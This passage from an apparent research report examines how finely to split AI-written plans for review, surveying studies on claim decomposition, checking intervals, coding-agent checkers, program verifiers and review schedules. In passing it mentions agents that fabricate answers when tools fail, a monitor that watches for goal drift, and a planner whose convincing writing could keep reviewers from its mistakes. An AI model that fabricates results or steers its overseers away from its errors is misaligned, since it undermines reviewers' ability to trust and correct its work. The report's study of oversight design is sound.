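| Magomere and colleagues' method | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore, which extracts only checkable facts | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore, which extracts every small fact | 22.9 | 65.5 |

The scores rise and then fall as the number of parts grows, which is consistent with a middle size being best, but the methods also differ in other ways. The learned rule used an older checker and split whole answers, while the other methods worked sentence by sentence. VeriScore and FActScore are easier to compare because they used the same language model to do the splitting and the same checker to judge the parts. VeriScore produced about eight parts, compared with about 23 for FActScore, and scored four points higher. But it may have gained by leaving out statements that nobody could check rather than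 by making fewer parts.

The two methods with about eight parts also differ by two points, so the number of parts is not the only thing that matters. Magomere and colleagues trained their model to write parts that make sense alone and that their checker judges correctly. This is similar to choosing both good boundaries and a good size for the steps of a plan.

Earlier work had found little benefit from splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports tests of eight checkers on claims that typically contained two to four facts. Splitting the claims improved GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. For the other seven checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also cost two to four times as much. MiniCheck's own best model lost 1.4 points. Its developers had trained it to verify several facts in one sentence, so it was already good at checking unsplit claims.

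*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) likewise notes that some studies report gains from splitting and others report losses. According to Lu and colleagues, Hu, Long and Wang found that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones. That makes sense if small parts help mainly because they are easier to check, since a strong checker can already handle the harder version.

### Giving each part its own evidence

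Anyone who splits a claim must also decide what evidence to show with each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumors posted on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumors into 1,169 parts. Annotators then read news articles about the events, marked the sentences relevant to each part, and labelled the part true, false or unverified.

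Qwen3-14B, a language model, classified rumors by whether they were true. Its F1 was 0.564 when it received the whole rumor and all the evidence. The table shows the results when it also received the parts, with different kinds of help.

| Verdicts supplied with the parts | All the evidence repeated for each part | Only the relevant evidence for each part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| The annotators' verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
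| Qwen3-14B's own earlier verdicts | 0.434 | 0.596 |

The largest gain over checking the whole rumor was 0.06, when the model was given both the relevant evidence for each part and the right answer, which a real checker would not have. With the evidence but not the answers, it did slightly worse than when it checked the whole rumor.

The bottom row is closest to real use. Mistaken verdicts on the parts did a lot of harm when all the evidence was repeated for every part, and much less when each part had its own evidence. These scores come from a smaller test set and varied a good deal between runs, so 0.596 is not clearly better than 0.564, but the drop to 0.434 is too large to attribute easily to those limitations.

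Akhter and colleagues also tested splitting on two other collections of claims, for which they had neither relevant evidence for each part nor verdicts on the parts. Splitting lowered F1 by 0.07 on a large set covering many subjects and made no clear difference on a small set about COVID-19. On the rumors, splitting without choosing evidence for each part had raised the score slightly, from 0.564 to 0.581. Splitting this way therefore seems unreliable and can make checking noticeably worse.

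The kind of mistake mattered too. Qwen3-14B detected 31 percent of the false parts. A smaller network detected 4 percent, but it labeled 35 percent of all parts "unverified," compared with 16 percent for Qwen3-14B. The scores for whole rumors were similar with either network. Akhter and colleagues conclude that admitting uncertainty does less damage than guessing wrongly. A plan reviewer could also have a third verdict, "cannot tell," but the hospital would have to follow up on each one. If the hospital treated these verdicts as approvals, a reviewer like the smaller network would let almost every flaw through.

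A part cut out of a sentence can lose its meaning. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's work and his Nobel Prize. After the split, one part reads "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921," which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. The paper's system detects the missing name and puts it back.

Action 104 in the hospital's plan, which refers to "the pharmacy in the directory," has the same defect. Repeating the whole 9,600-word plan beside every action would supply the missing context, but the rumor experiment suggests that this would work poorly. Showing the directory's entries beside action 104 would be better, but someone has to know that those entries are relevant, and figuring that out is much of the work of finding the flaw.

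### Checking a solution while it is being written

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied how often a checker judged mathematical solutions while a language model was writing them. The checker ran once every g paragraphs, and the smallest interval was one paragraph.

Their method, VG-Search, works on several solutions to the same problem at once. In one version, the checker scores 16 unfinished solutions and the system keeps the best four. If g = 3, the model adds two paragraphs to each of these four, then writes four alternatives for the next paragraph. The checker scores the resulting 16 solutions, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. If g = 1, the checker scores the alternatives after every paragraph. If g equals the length of the whole solution, it scores only finished solutions.

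The best interval differed between the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Checker | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (strong) | 1.5 billion parameters | Every third paragraph |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (medium) | 7 billion parameters | Every second paragraph |
| Llama-3.2-3B, without special training in mathematics (weak) | 1.5 billion parameters | Every paragraph |

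The strong model's best accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher with checks at every third paragraph than with checks at every paragraph. Checking every third paragraph could also match the accuracy of checking every paragraph with about a quarter of the computation. Chen and colleagues think that a strong model can write several correct paragraphs in a row, so a check after each one adds little. In more than half of cases, the checker's score changed by less than 1 percent of its range over two paragraphs. The weak model made more mistakes and needed constant guidance from the checker.

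More frequent checks gave mixed results for the strong and medium models. When little computing power was available, checking every paragraph was often safer. For the medium model, four paragraphs was too long to wait between checks.

The results for hard problems conflict. On MATH, which has five levels of difficulty, Chen and colleagues looked for the longest interval between checks that kept at least 95 percent of the accuracy of checking every paragraph. This interval became shorter as the problems became harder, and at the two hardest levels it was often only one or two paragraphs when computing was limited. But on AIME, a set of still harder problems, longer intervals tended to do better once enough computing was available. Chen and colleagues suggest that trying many different approaches helps on these problems, or that the checker's scores are less reliable on them. An unreliable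 checker has more chances to discard a good solution when it checks often.

In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that fine checking is better whenever computing is plentiful. But in their high-budget test, coarse checking did better on easy problems, 89.7 percent to 87.4 percent.

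### Why the interval is not a pure test of detection

A longer interval in VG-Search changes what the model writes as well as what the checker sees. Let B₁ be the number of solutions that the system keeps after a check and B₂ the number of alternatives it then writes for each. Every cycle adds g paragraphs to a solution but requires the model to write

B₁(g − 1 + B₂)

paragraphs. With B₂ = 4, that comes to 4B₁ paragraphs of writing for each paragraph of progress when g = 1, but only 2B₁ when g = 3. The system can therefore keep twice as many solutions for the same amount of writing. Some of the advantage of checking every third paragraph may come from this wider search, and have nothing to do with how well the checker judges longer pieces.

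The alternatives are also less varied. When g = 3, the four versions of each solution share two new paragraphs and differ only in the third. If the mistake is in the shared part, all four versions contain it, and the system has to fall back on one of the other solutions.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for frequent checks with a monkey that types random letters until it produces a given text. Suppose the text has 12 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, and a perfect checker makes the monkey repeat any piece that is wrong. If the checker reviews each letter, the monkey needs about 26 × 12 = 312 attempts. If it reviews three letters at a time, the monkey needs about 26³ = 17,576 attempts for each of four pieces, or about 70,000 in total. Large steps were expensive in MAKER for the same reason. A model that is strong at mathematics is much more likely than the monkey to get each piece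 right, so lengthening the interval between checks adds far less work.

None of this applies directly to a finished plan. The hospital's reviewer isn't choosing among 16 continuations, and it doesn't matter whether the reviewer finds a flaw in action 98 early or late, as long as someone repairs it before the work starts. If the planner makes half as many mistakes of every kind, the formula for U(s) gives half as many undetected flaws at every size, so the best size stays the same. In VG-Search, the planner's skill changes the best interval because later paragraphs build on earlier ones during the search.

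The experiments are more relevant to a hospital that reviews a plan while the AI system is still writing it. If the planner chooses the wrong table of drug codes at action 98, it may base dozens of later actions on that choice, and an early check would prevent this wasted work. A hospital with an unreliable planner would therefore have good reason to check often, even if its reviewer judged long steps as accurately as short ones.

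Chen and colleagues also compared frequent checks by a small checker with less frequent checks by a larger, better one. When computing was plentiful, using a 7-billion-parameter checker on every second paragraph gave higher accuracy than using a 1.5-billion-parameter checker on every paragraph, but it gave lower accuracy when computing was limited. If the same holds for people, a hospital with enough time might do better with 20 verdicts from an experienced pharmacist than with 40 from someone who doesn't know the drugs.

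### Comparing a coding agent's actions

A coding agent repairs software through a series of actions, such as opening a file, changing code or running a test. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied how many of these actions deserve a closer look, in which the agent proposes alternatives and a checker chooses which one to carry out.

Zou and colleagues tested a small checker that scores every action an agent proposes. The agent carries out high-scoring actions immediately, but has to propose alternatives if the score falls below a threshold. They used MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

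| When the agent proposed alternatives | Share of actions | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| After low scores, with a simple checker | 0.45% | 76.9% | 1.05 |
| After low scores, with a checker that first writes its own criteria | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Always, with a small checker choosing | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Always, with the agent's own model choosing | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |

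The agent needed about 47 actions per problem, so 0.45 percent of actions is roughly one every five problems. Comparing alternatives at so few actions worked at least as well as comparing them at every action, at half the cost or less. The gains in problems solved were less than two percentage points, and repeated runs differed by around one point. But a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed the same pattern. It solved 72.6 percent of problems without any comparisons, 74.3 percent with a few, and 72.5 or 72.7 percent with comparisons at every action.

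The contrast was larger on a subset of 202 problems whose outcomes varied more from run to run. The agent solved 72.3 percent of them when it compared alternatives for 0.47 percent of its actions, 67.2 percent when it did so for every action, and 68.5 percent when it never did. Zou and colleagues used this subset to choose the threshold, and 72.3 percent is the best result from the several settings they tried, so the five-point gap probably overstates the difference on new problems.

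The checker scored every action, but fewer than 1 percent went on to the resource-intensive comparison. The experiment therefore supports checking every action quickly and a few closely, but not skipping most of a plan. Each action was a separate item throughout, so Zou and colleagues varied how often the system checked closely, not how large a step it judged.

The results depended on which actions were chosen for comparison with alternatives. In single runs on all 500 problems, comparing alternatives at every fifth action solved 75.0 percent, slightly less than making no comparisons. Comparing them only in the last phase, which contained 4 percent of the actions, solved 76.6 percent.

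Extra comparisons can do harm because the checker may replace a good action with a worse one. Like false alarms, these mistakes add up. If the checker made one in 1 percent of comparisons, an agent that made 46 comparisons would lose at least one good action 37 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues suggest that their trained checker was especially prone to such mistakes. It had learned from alternatives that differed clearly, while the agent's own alternatives often differed only slightly.

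For a plan, the equivalent is a false alarm that leads the planner to change a sound step and break it. The link between U(s) and assurance assumed that repairs never introduce flaws. If they sometimes do, small steps have another disadvantage, because more verdicts usually mean more false alarms. A hospital could catch some of this damage by reviewing every repaired step again.

Review can also change how an agent works. In another version, Zou and colleagues told the agent that a checker would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. The share of problems it solved fell from 75.5 to about 70 percent. Its work differed most from the usual pattern early on, when it moved from exploring the problem to fixing it, and Zou and colleagues suggest that having to write alternatives interfered. A planner that must divide its work into many pieces for review might also plan differently,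 and an experiment that splits finished plans would not show this.

### Proving that a program is correct

Program verifiers use a different kind of checker. They translate a program into logical formulas and pass them to a *solver*, which looks for either a proof that nothing can go wrong or a case in which something does. The step size is how much of the program goes into each formula.

Small steps can make this much slower. A program with ten yes-or-no choices in a row has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through it, and a verifier that handles one instruction at a time may have to follow many of them separately. In *large-block encoding*, developed by Dirk Beyer and colleagues, the verifier combines a whole stretch of code without loops into a single formula, so the solver can consider all 1,024 paths in one query, although that query is harder. In a later version, *adjustable-block encoding*,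 the user can set where the blocks end.

Splitting also loses information. Suppose one block of a program sets x to a number from 1 to 10 and copies it into y, and the next block divides by y − x + 1. The divisor is always 1, so the program is safe. But if the verifier passes on only the fact that both numbers lie between 1 and 10, the divisor could be anything from −8 to 10, including zero, and the verifier raises a false alarm. Checking both blocks in one formula avoids this because the formula includes the fact that x and y are equal.

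*Challenges in Decomposing Encodings of Verification Problems* (Schrammel, 2016) describes a conflict encountered when proving that programs eventually stop. Large formulas give more precise answers, but the solver can handle only so much at once. Dividing programs by procedure, a named unit of code, made the analysis considerably more efficient. But it was very imprecise for procedures that call themselves, because the two parts of the proof then depended on each other. Schrammel recommends splitting problems this way only when they exceed the solver's capacity.

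A solver gets slower as the formula grows and eventually runs out of time or memory. But if the formula describes the program correctly and the solver has no bugs, a proof of a large block is as trustworthy as a proof of a small one. In U(s), the misses inside steps would then be zero at every size the solver can finish, so the best step would be the largest one it can handle. Human reviewers get no such clear signal when a step is too large, and they keep giving verdicts, which get worse.

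Verifiers and reviewers also make different errors at boundaries. A careful verifier assumes the worst wherever information is missing, so lost information causes false alarms. The reviewer of action 104 is more likely to assume that the directory is complete, and so miss the problem.

Language models resemble people more than solvers in this respect, since they can also return a wrong verdict without warning. The hospital could still use a solver for the parts of its plan that someone can state exactly. A solver, or even a short program, could add up all 60 outages and compare the total with the four-hour limit, or confirm that every place that now receives orders is in the new directory. These checks should cover all 240 actions at once. A solver couldn't decide whether the opioid's default frequency is medically sensible unless someone gave it the permitted range.

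### What carries over to plans

In all three fields, the smallest unit was a poor default, and the best size depended on what the checker could handle. A solver should get as much as it can finish. One language model's confidence was highest when given four facts at a time, and another's when given one. Splits did the most harm when they cut off information the checker needed, whether a name, a piece of evidence or the relation between two numbers.

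The specific sizes are much less useful. The fact-checking experiments with the widest range of sizes used checkers with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the mathematical experiments used models with at most 8 billion. GPT-4, the strongest checker in the 2024 tests, is now several generations old. Zou and colleagues used recent models, but their checker had only 4 billion parameters. The claims were also much shorter than a plan. Even a claim with 16 facts might have only about 100 words, while a full description of one of the hospital's 15 stages takes 640.

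If splitting mainly helps weak checkers, today's best models should be able to judge larger steps than these experiments suggest. The formula for U(s) supports this only if the models have improved more at judging long steps than at anything else. In the hospital example, cutting only the misses inside steps to a quarter raises the best size from about six actions to about 14. If the errors at interfaces and those from the number of verdicts also fall to a quarter, the best size stays at six, and the expected number of undetected flaws drops from 0.38 to about 0.1.

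## Using different step sizes within one plan

The formula for U(s) treats every action as equally hard to review. In a real plan, copying imaging reports may be routine, while only a pharmacist would recognize a wrong drug setting. Suppose half of the hospital's 240 actions are hard to review and cause four times as many misses inside steps as in the earlier example, while the other half are easy and cause a quarter as many. The best step size is two or three actions for the hard half and about 14 for the easy half. With steps of three actions in the hard half and 15 in the easy half, the reviewer gives 48 verdicts and leaves an average of 0.44 flaws undetected. With the best single size, four actions, the reviewer gives 60 verdicts and leaves an average of 0.50.

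That is a 13 percent improvement, even though one half is 16 times as hard as the other. It also depends on knowing which actions are hard.

### Cutting where few dependencies cross

A *design structure matrix* is a square table that lists the same items down the side and across the top and marks where one depends on another. According to *Introduction to DSM*, engineers use these tables to find modules and put work in a sensible order. The one below covers a dozen of the hospital's actions. A × means that the action in the row needs something from the action in the column.

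| Action | 57 | 58 | 97 | 98 | 101 | 103 | 104 | 112 | 113 | 114 | 115 | 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57: list the places that receive orders | | | | | | | | | | | | |
| 58: fill in the directory | × | | | | | | | | | | | |
| 97: export the medication lists | | | | | | | | | | | | |
| 98: convert the drug codes | | | × | | | | | | | | | |
| 101: set the opioid's default frequency | | | | × | | | | | | | | |
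| 103: load the medication lists | | | | × | × | | | | | | | |
| 104: send prescriptions to the pharmacy | | × | | | | × | | | | | | |
| 112: compare old and new lists | | | × | | | × | | | | | | |
| 113: export the allergies | | | | | | | | | | | | |
| 114: convert the allergy codes | | | | | | | | | × | | | |
| 115: load the allergies | | | | | | | | | | × | | |
| 116: test allergy warnings against medications | | | | | | × | | | | | × | |

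To choose the steps, someone rearranges the rows and columns until most of the marks fall into blocks, and makes each block a step. *Clustering a DSM* describes the goal as groups that contain most of the interactions, with few links between groups. Here are four ways to divide the 12 actions and their 13 dependencies into three steps:

| Split | Steps | Dependencies that cross |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in plan order | 57, 58, 97, 98 / 101, 103, 104, 112 / 113–116 | 5 |
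| By stage of the work | 57, 58 / 97, 98, 101, 103, 104, 112 / 113–116 | 2 |
| With everything about order destinations together | 57, 58, 104 / 97, 98, 101, 103, 112 / 113–116 | 2 |
| With action 104 in two steps | 57, 58, 104 / 97, 98, 101, 103, 104, 112 / 113–116 | 1 |

Splitting the plan along the clusters reduces the crossings from five to two without changing the number of steps. Putting action 104 in two steps removes another crossing, but it then has to be reviewed twice. *Clustering a DSM* uses the same kind of overlap to divide seven people into three teams, with one person on two teams so that neither has to grow much.

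Counting crossings is not enough to choose a split. Making actions 57 and 113 separate steps and grouping the other ten also gives two crossings, and a single step gives none, so the hospital must also set a maximum step size. The count also treats all dependencies as equally important. Two of the splits have two crossings each, but only one lets the reviewer see actions 58 and 104 together and notice the missing pharmacy.

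The matrix must also be complete. As with contracts, a planner that forgot the pharmacy could easily leave out the mark in row 104, column 58. The 60 independent outages have no marks.

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning by language models. The method maps the dependencies between statements and groups them into blocks. Each block must be a complete unit, such as a paragraph, and the checker judges it only after approving everything it depends on. In the hospital's plan, the reviewer would judge the medication lists before the step containing action 104, which depends on them.

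Fang and colleagues check arithmetic one statement at a time, where the dependencies are clear. They check ordinary language one paragraph at a time, because a system that tries to extract the exact premises of each sentence often gets them wrong. They report better results than from checking whole solutions or splitting them in other ways, but a person still has to choose the unit for each kind of task.

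### Splitting until the remaining risk is acceptable

Industrial psychologists faced the question of when to stop splitting in the 1960s, when they developed *hierarchical task analysis* to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. An analyst begins with the goal of a job, divides it into smaller goals, and keeps dividing. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, gives a stopping rule that he and Duncan published in 1967. The analyst stops when

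p × c

is acceptable, where p is the probability of failure and c is its cost.

For plan review, p can be the probability that a step contains a flaw the reviewer misses, and c the harm the flaw would do. Suppose the hospital accepts an expected loss of up to $2,000 per step. With invented numbers, the rule works like this:

| Step | p | c | p × c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging reports (16 actions) | 4% | $20,000 | $800 | Stop |
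| Medication lists (97–112) | 4% | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | Split |
| Preparing the lists (97–102) | 1.5% | $1,000,000 | $15,000 | Split |
| Opioid frequency (101) | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Stop |

The reviewer judges 16 actions at once where mistakes would do little harm, and one at a time where they could kill someone. The learned rule of Lu and colleagues stops splitting when it no longer raises a checker's confidence, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do.

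The reasoning behind hierarchical task analysis also favors working on the largest source of error. If three parts of a job have independent errors with standard deviations of 6, 2 and 1, the total error has a standard deviation of √41, or about 6.4. Halving the largest reduces the total to 3.7, while halving both of the others reduces it only to 6.1. In plan review, undetected flaws add up directly, so the contrast would be smaller, but the largest source would still offer the most room for improvement.

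People can get around a fixed limit per step by splitting a step into smaller ones. Suppose a step has an expected loss of $20,000 and someone cuts it into ten equal parts, which the reviewer judges no more accurately than the whole. Each part has an expected loss of $2,000 and passes, though the total is still $20,000. The hospital can prevent this by setting a limit for the whole plan and dividing it among the steps, as with a running total of risk.

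The rule also needs values of p and c, which Annett says analysts can often only estimate. Many analysts don't use a rule. In a survey of 30 task analyses in the defense industry, only half stated when to stop. The method also takes practice. Students who had learned its main features did poorly when they used it to analyze painting a door or making a cup of tea. Another group found it the slowest of 11 methods. A hospital would probably do better to apply the rule to a few dangerous stages than to all 240 actions.

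### Letting the reader open each claim

Mathematicians also have to decide how much of an argument to spell out. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport writes each proof as a short list of numbered claims. Every claim has its own proof, which may be one line or another list of smaller claims. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) explains that a reader on a computer would at first see only the top level and could open a claim to see why it is true. Every list ends with a "Q.E.D." step, which must explain why the claims above it are enough to prove the result.

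Part of the hospital's plan might look like this:

- Claim 3: Every active prescription reaches a pharmacy that can fill it.
  - Claim 3.1: Action 103 loads every active prescription.
  - Claim 3.2: The directory from action 58 includes every pharmacy that fills them.
  - Claim 3.3: Action 104 sends each prescription to its pharmacy in the directory.
  - Q.E.D.: Claim 3 follows from 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

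A reviewer who opens claim 3.2 will look for the hospital pharmacy in the directory and not find it. The Q.E.D. step can also catch a flaw that is spread across many steps. If the planner claims that the staff lose access to the records for at most four hours in total, it has to add up the 60 outages to justify this.

Lamport tried the method on a four-sentence proof from a respected calculus textbook, which shows that a function with a positive slope throughout an interval is increasing there. The proof begins by choosing two points in the interval. Written as a numbered claim, this step needs a justification, but there isn't one, because the book's definition allows an interval with only one point. Investigating this led Lamport to notice that the textbook never explains why choosing two points would prove the theorem. Expanding another claim showed that the proof relied on an earlier theorem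 without mentioning it. The theorem is true, but gaps like these could conceal a real error.

Writing out the missing reasons made the proof about 40 percent longer. Lamport advises authors who want to be sure of a result to add detail wherever a claim has the slightest chance of being wrong, but readers can stop whenever they are satisfied. Stopping early is risky in plan review, where a reviewer might accept "the default doses are safe" and never open it to see action 101. A planner that writes convincingly could unintentionally keep reviewers away from its mistakes. The hospital could require reviewers to open every claim with a high p × c, however plausible it sounds.

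Even a careful reader can miss an error in a structured proof. One mathematician wrote out a textbook proof in Lamport's style to find an error he knew was there, but after hours of effort he found it only when he typed up his work for Lamport to read. One referee found a set of very detailed structured proofs tedious, while another thought this structure might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable. The evidence for the method comes mostly from Lamport's own experience over about 20 years, with no controlled comparison.

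### Halving a dispute

If two parties disagree about the result of a long calculation, a referee can find the source of the disagreement without repeating the work. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a client with a weak computer who gives the same calculation to several servers and is guaranteed the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

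Suppose two servers each perform 1,048,576 operations and report different results. The referee asks both for the state of the calculation after operation 524,288, meaning everything in the machine's memory at that point. If the states match, the servers must diverge in the second half; otherwise, they diverge in the first. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single operation, with matching states before it and different states after it. The referee performs that operation and learns which server was wrong.

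The full states may be far too large to send. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022), the servers instead send a *hash* of each state, a short code calculated from the data. Finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible. The hashes form a tree, which lets a server prove what was in the few memory cells that the disputed operation uses, so the referee never needs the rest.

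Debaters with an obfuscated argument can't use this method, because neither of them knows which half contains the error. The servers don't need to know in advance, since each can recompute its state at any point and the referee can compare the two states.

The comparison works only if honest servers produce exactly the same states. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) had to enforce this condition in *Verde*, which applies the method to training and running AI models. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add in different orders, so two honest servers could get different results. Arun and colleagues wrote software that forces every chip to use the same order. It adds less than 30 percent to the time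 for large matrix multiplications and about 60 percent for training or running a language model with a billion parameters.

They also split the disputed part into more than two pieces at a time instead of halving it. With 20 pieces per round, five rounds are enough for a million operations. The servers have to repeat only about 5 percent of the calculation, because each round covers a twentieth of the part before it.

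Most plans have no such exact states. If two AI systems each wrote a plan for the hospital, the state after action 120 in one plan would have no counterpart in the other. Two reviewers who disagreed about the same plan might both write "the medication lists are ready" at the halfway point and mean different things. Even if they narrowed their dispute to action 101, the referee could not settle it by calculation, because deciding whether a dose is safe takes medical judgement.

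The method could still help with long calculations inside the plan. For short ones, such as converting 50,000 drug codes, the hospital can have two programs do the work and compare every line. Either way, a comparison finds only disagreements. If both programs use the same wrong table of codes, their results will match and nobody will look further. Similarly, Arun and colleagues note that if every server is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong answer.

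### Reviewing more often at the start

When an AI system does its work in stages, the hospital can also vary the time between reviews. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider a person who can review an agent's work a fixed number of times, and who wants to minimize the sum of the errors in the final result and the cost of the reviews. They prove that the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work proceeds. Their model makes five assumptions:

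- Once the agent's information at the last review is known, its later drafts have no bearing on what the person wants from later stages.
- The expected error some number of stages after a review depends only on that number, and not on when the review took place.
- The next review reduces the error in each new stage to a fixed fraction of what it was.
- The error grows with the number of stages since the last review.
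- A review costs more the later it takes place, because the person has to read a longer draft.

The result holds because reviews take more effort as the draft grows. Suppose a schedule has a gap of five stages followed by a gap of three. Swapping them doesn't change the total error, which depends only on the lengths of the gaps, but it moves the review between them two stages earlier, when the draft is shorter and takes less effort to review. Luo and Ding prove that when review effort is ignored, the best gaps differ by at most one stage.

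The table applies the formulas to ten stages with three reviews. The error in a stage grows by one unit for each stage since the last review, and a later review reduces that error to a fifth of its size. Each review adds a penalty of 0.4 units per stage of the draft.

| Reviews after stages | Error | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 3, 6 and 9 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
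| 5, 8 and 9 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 14.2 |

Evenly spaced reviews leave the least error here. The schedule with growing gaps has the lowest total only because it saves reading time. If the hospital's reviewer reads only the new actions each time, with a short list of the conditions that earlier steps guarantee, reviews late in the plan need not take longer than early ones, and there is no longer a reason to prefer growing gaps.

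Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two tasks with ten stages each. In the first task, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and in the second it built ten web pages. AI models stood in for human reviewers and also scored the results from 1 to 10. Luo and Ding measured review effort for the related-work sections by the number of tokens the reviewer read, and for the web pages by the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place.

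| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Papers: cost | Papers: quality | Web pages: cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | – | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

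Reviews clearly improved both the papers and the web pages, but their timing hardly affected the quality of the papers. The five schedules with reviews produced paper scores within 0.2 points of one another, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Timing mattered more for the web pages, where three reviews at the very start or near the end did worse than reviews spread through the work.

These results are only weak evidence for growing gaps. Luo and Ding call the schedule with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 "uniform," but it also follows their rule because its gaps never shrink. Only the last schedule in the table breaks the rule. Both tests are also set up so that later reviews take more work, since the reviewer either rereads the whole draft or does an amount of work set equal to the stage number.

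Another reason to review early, separate from the effort of reading, is that faults can enter a run long before they cause a visible failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by systems of several AI agents. The typical fault entered 18 percent of the way through a run, and the typical delay before visible failure was 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents seldom acted on it. The faults may seem earlier than a human analyst would judge, because an AI model identified them and was told to look for the earliest one that led to the failure. In 37 of the 88 runs with human labels, the model chose an earlier point than the people had.

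Early reviews shouldn't take attention away from dangerous late actions. Luo and Ding's model treats an error in the hospital's final switchover like any other, and if the burden of review rises steeply enough, it puts all the reviews at the start and leaves the rest of the work unchecked. They do suggest a final review in practice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) instead recommends concentrating attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the user. By that standard, the hospital should review the switchover closely wherever it falls in the schedule.

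### Reviewing the steps and then the whole

The hospital can also review the same plan both in small steps, to catch local mistakes, and as a whole, to catch mistakes in how the steps fit together. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that does this for mathematical proofs. After AI reviewers check the sections separately, others read the complete proof with the original problem. They look for results used under the wrong assumptions, definitions that change between sections, missing cases, and a conclusion that doesn't answer the question. They also check whether the finished proof includes a claim that an earlier reviewer doubted.

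One concrete, fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if most reviewers approve it. If the defect lies between two sections, the reviewers name both. For the missing pharmacy, they would name actions 58 and 104, which gives the planner a better idea of what to repair than rejecting either one alone.

Step-by-step checks and checks of the whole seem to miss different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks an argument step by step with two AI judges that read it as a whole. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 of 105 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. For each pair of methods, the problems both got wrong were between 14 and 36 percent of those either got wrong. These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 problems. The step-by-step checks were better at exposing hidden assumptions but could miss errors that required wider context to detect.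 Someone who combines the methods has to decide which to believe when they disagree, and rejecting whatever any of them rejects will increase false alarms.

*GNNVerifier* (2026) separately scores the steps of an AI-written plan, the links between steps, and the plan as a whole. Scoring the links lets a reviewer judge each dependency on its own. For example, a reviewer could approve steps 58 and 104 but reject the link between them.

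An automated checker's final pass can take little compute. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a second AI model monitors an agent during its work and again at the end. Monitoring the steps takes an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while checking the final answer takes at most one. But an early version of the final check, which only asked the model whether the answer was made up, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of its 118 rejections). The improved version uses ordinary code for most of the check and asks the model only whether the agent has drifted from its goal. Similarly, if a program checks the outages and the directory, the hospital's final reviewer can concentrate on the plan's purpose and other matters of judgement.

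The second pass has a larger downside when the reviewer is human. In the earlier example with 20 seconds of context per step, steps of six actions leave an average of 0.40 undetected flaws per plan. If the reviewer spends 48 of the 240 minutes reading the whole plan, the step reviews become hastier and leave about 0.50. The second pass therefore has to catch an average of 0.10 flaws per plan to break even. It would do so if it found a fifth of the flaws that the step reviews miss, or if one plan in ten had a spread flaw like the five-hour outage and the reviewer always caught it.
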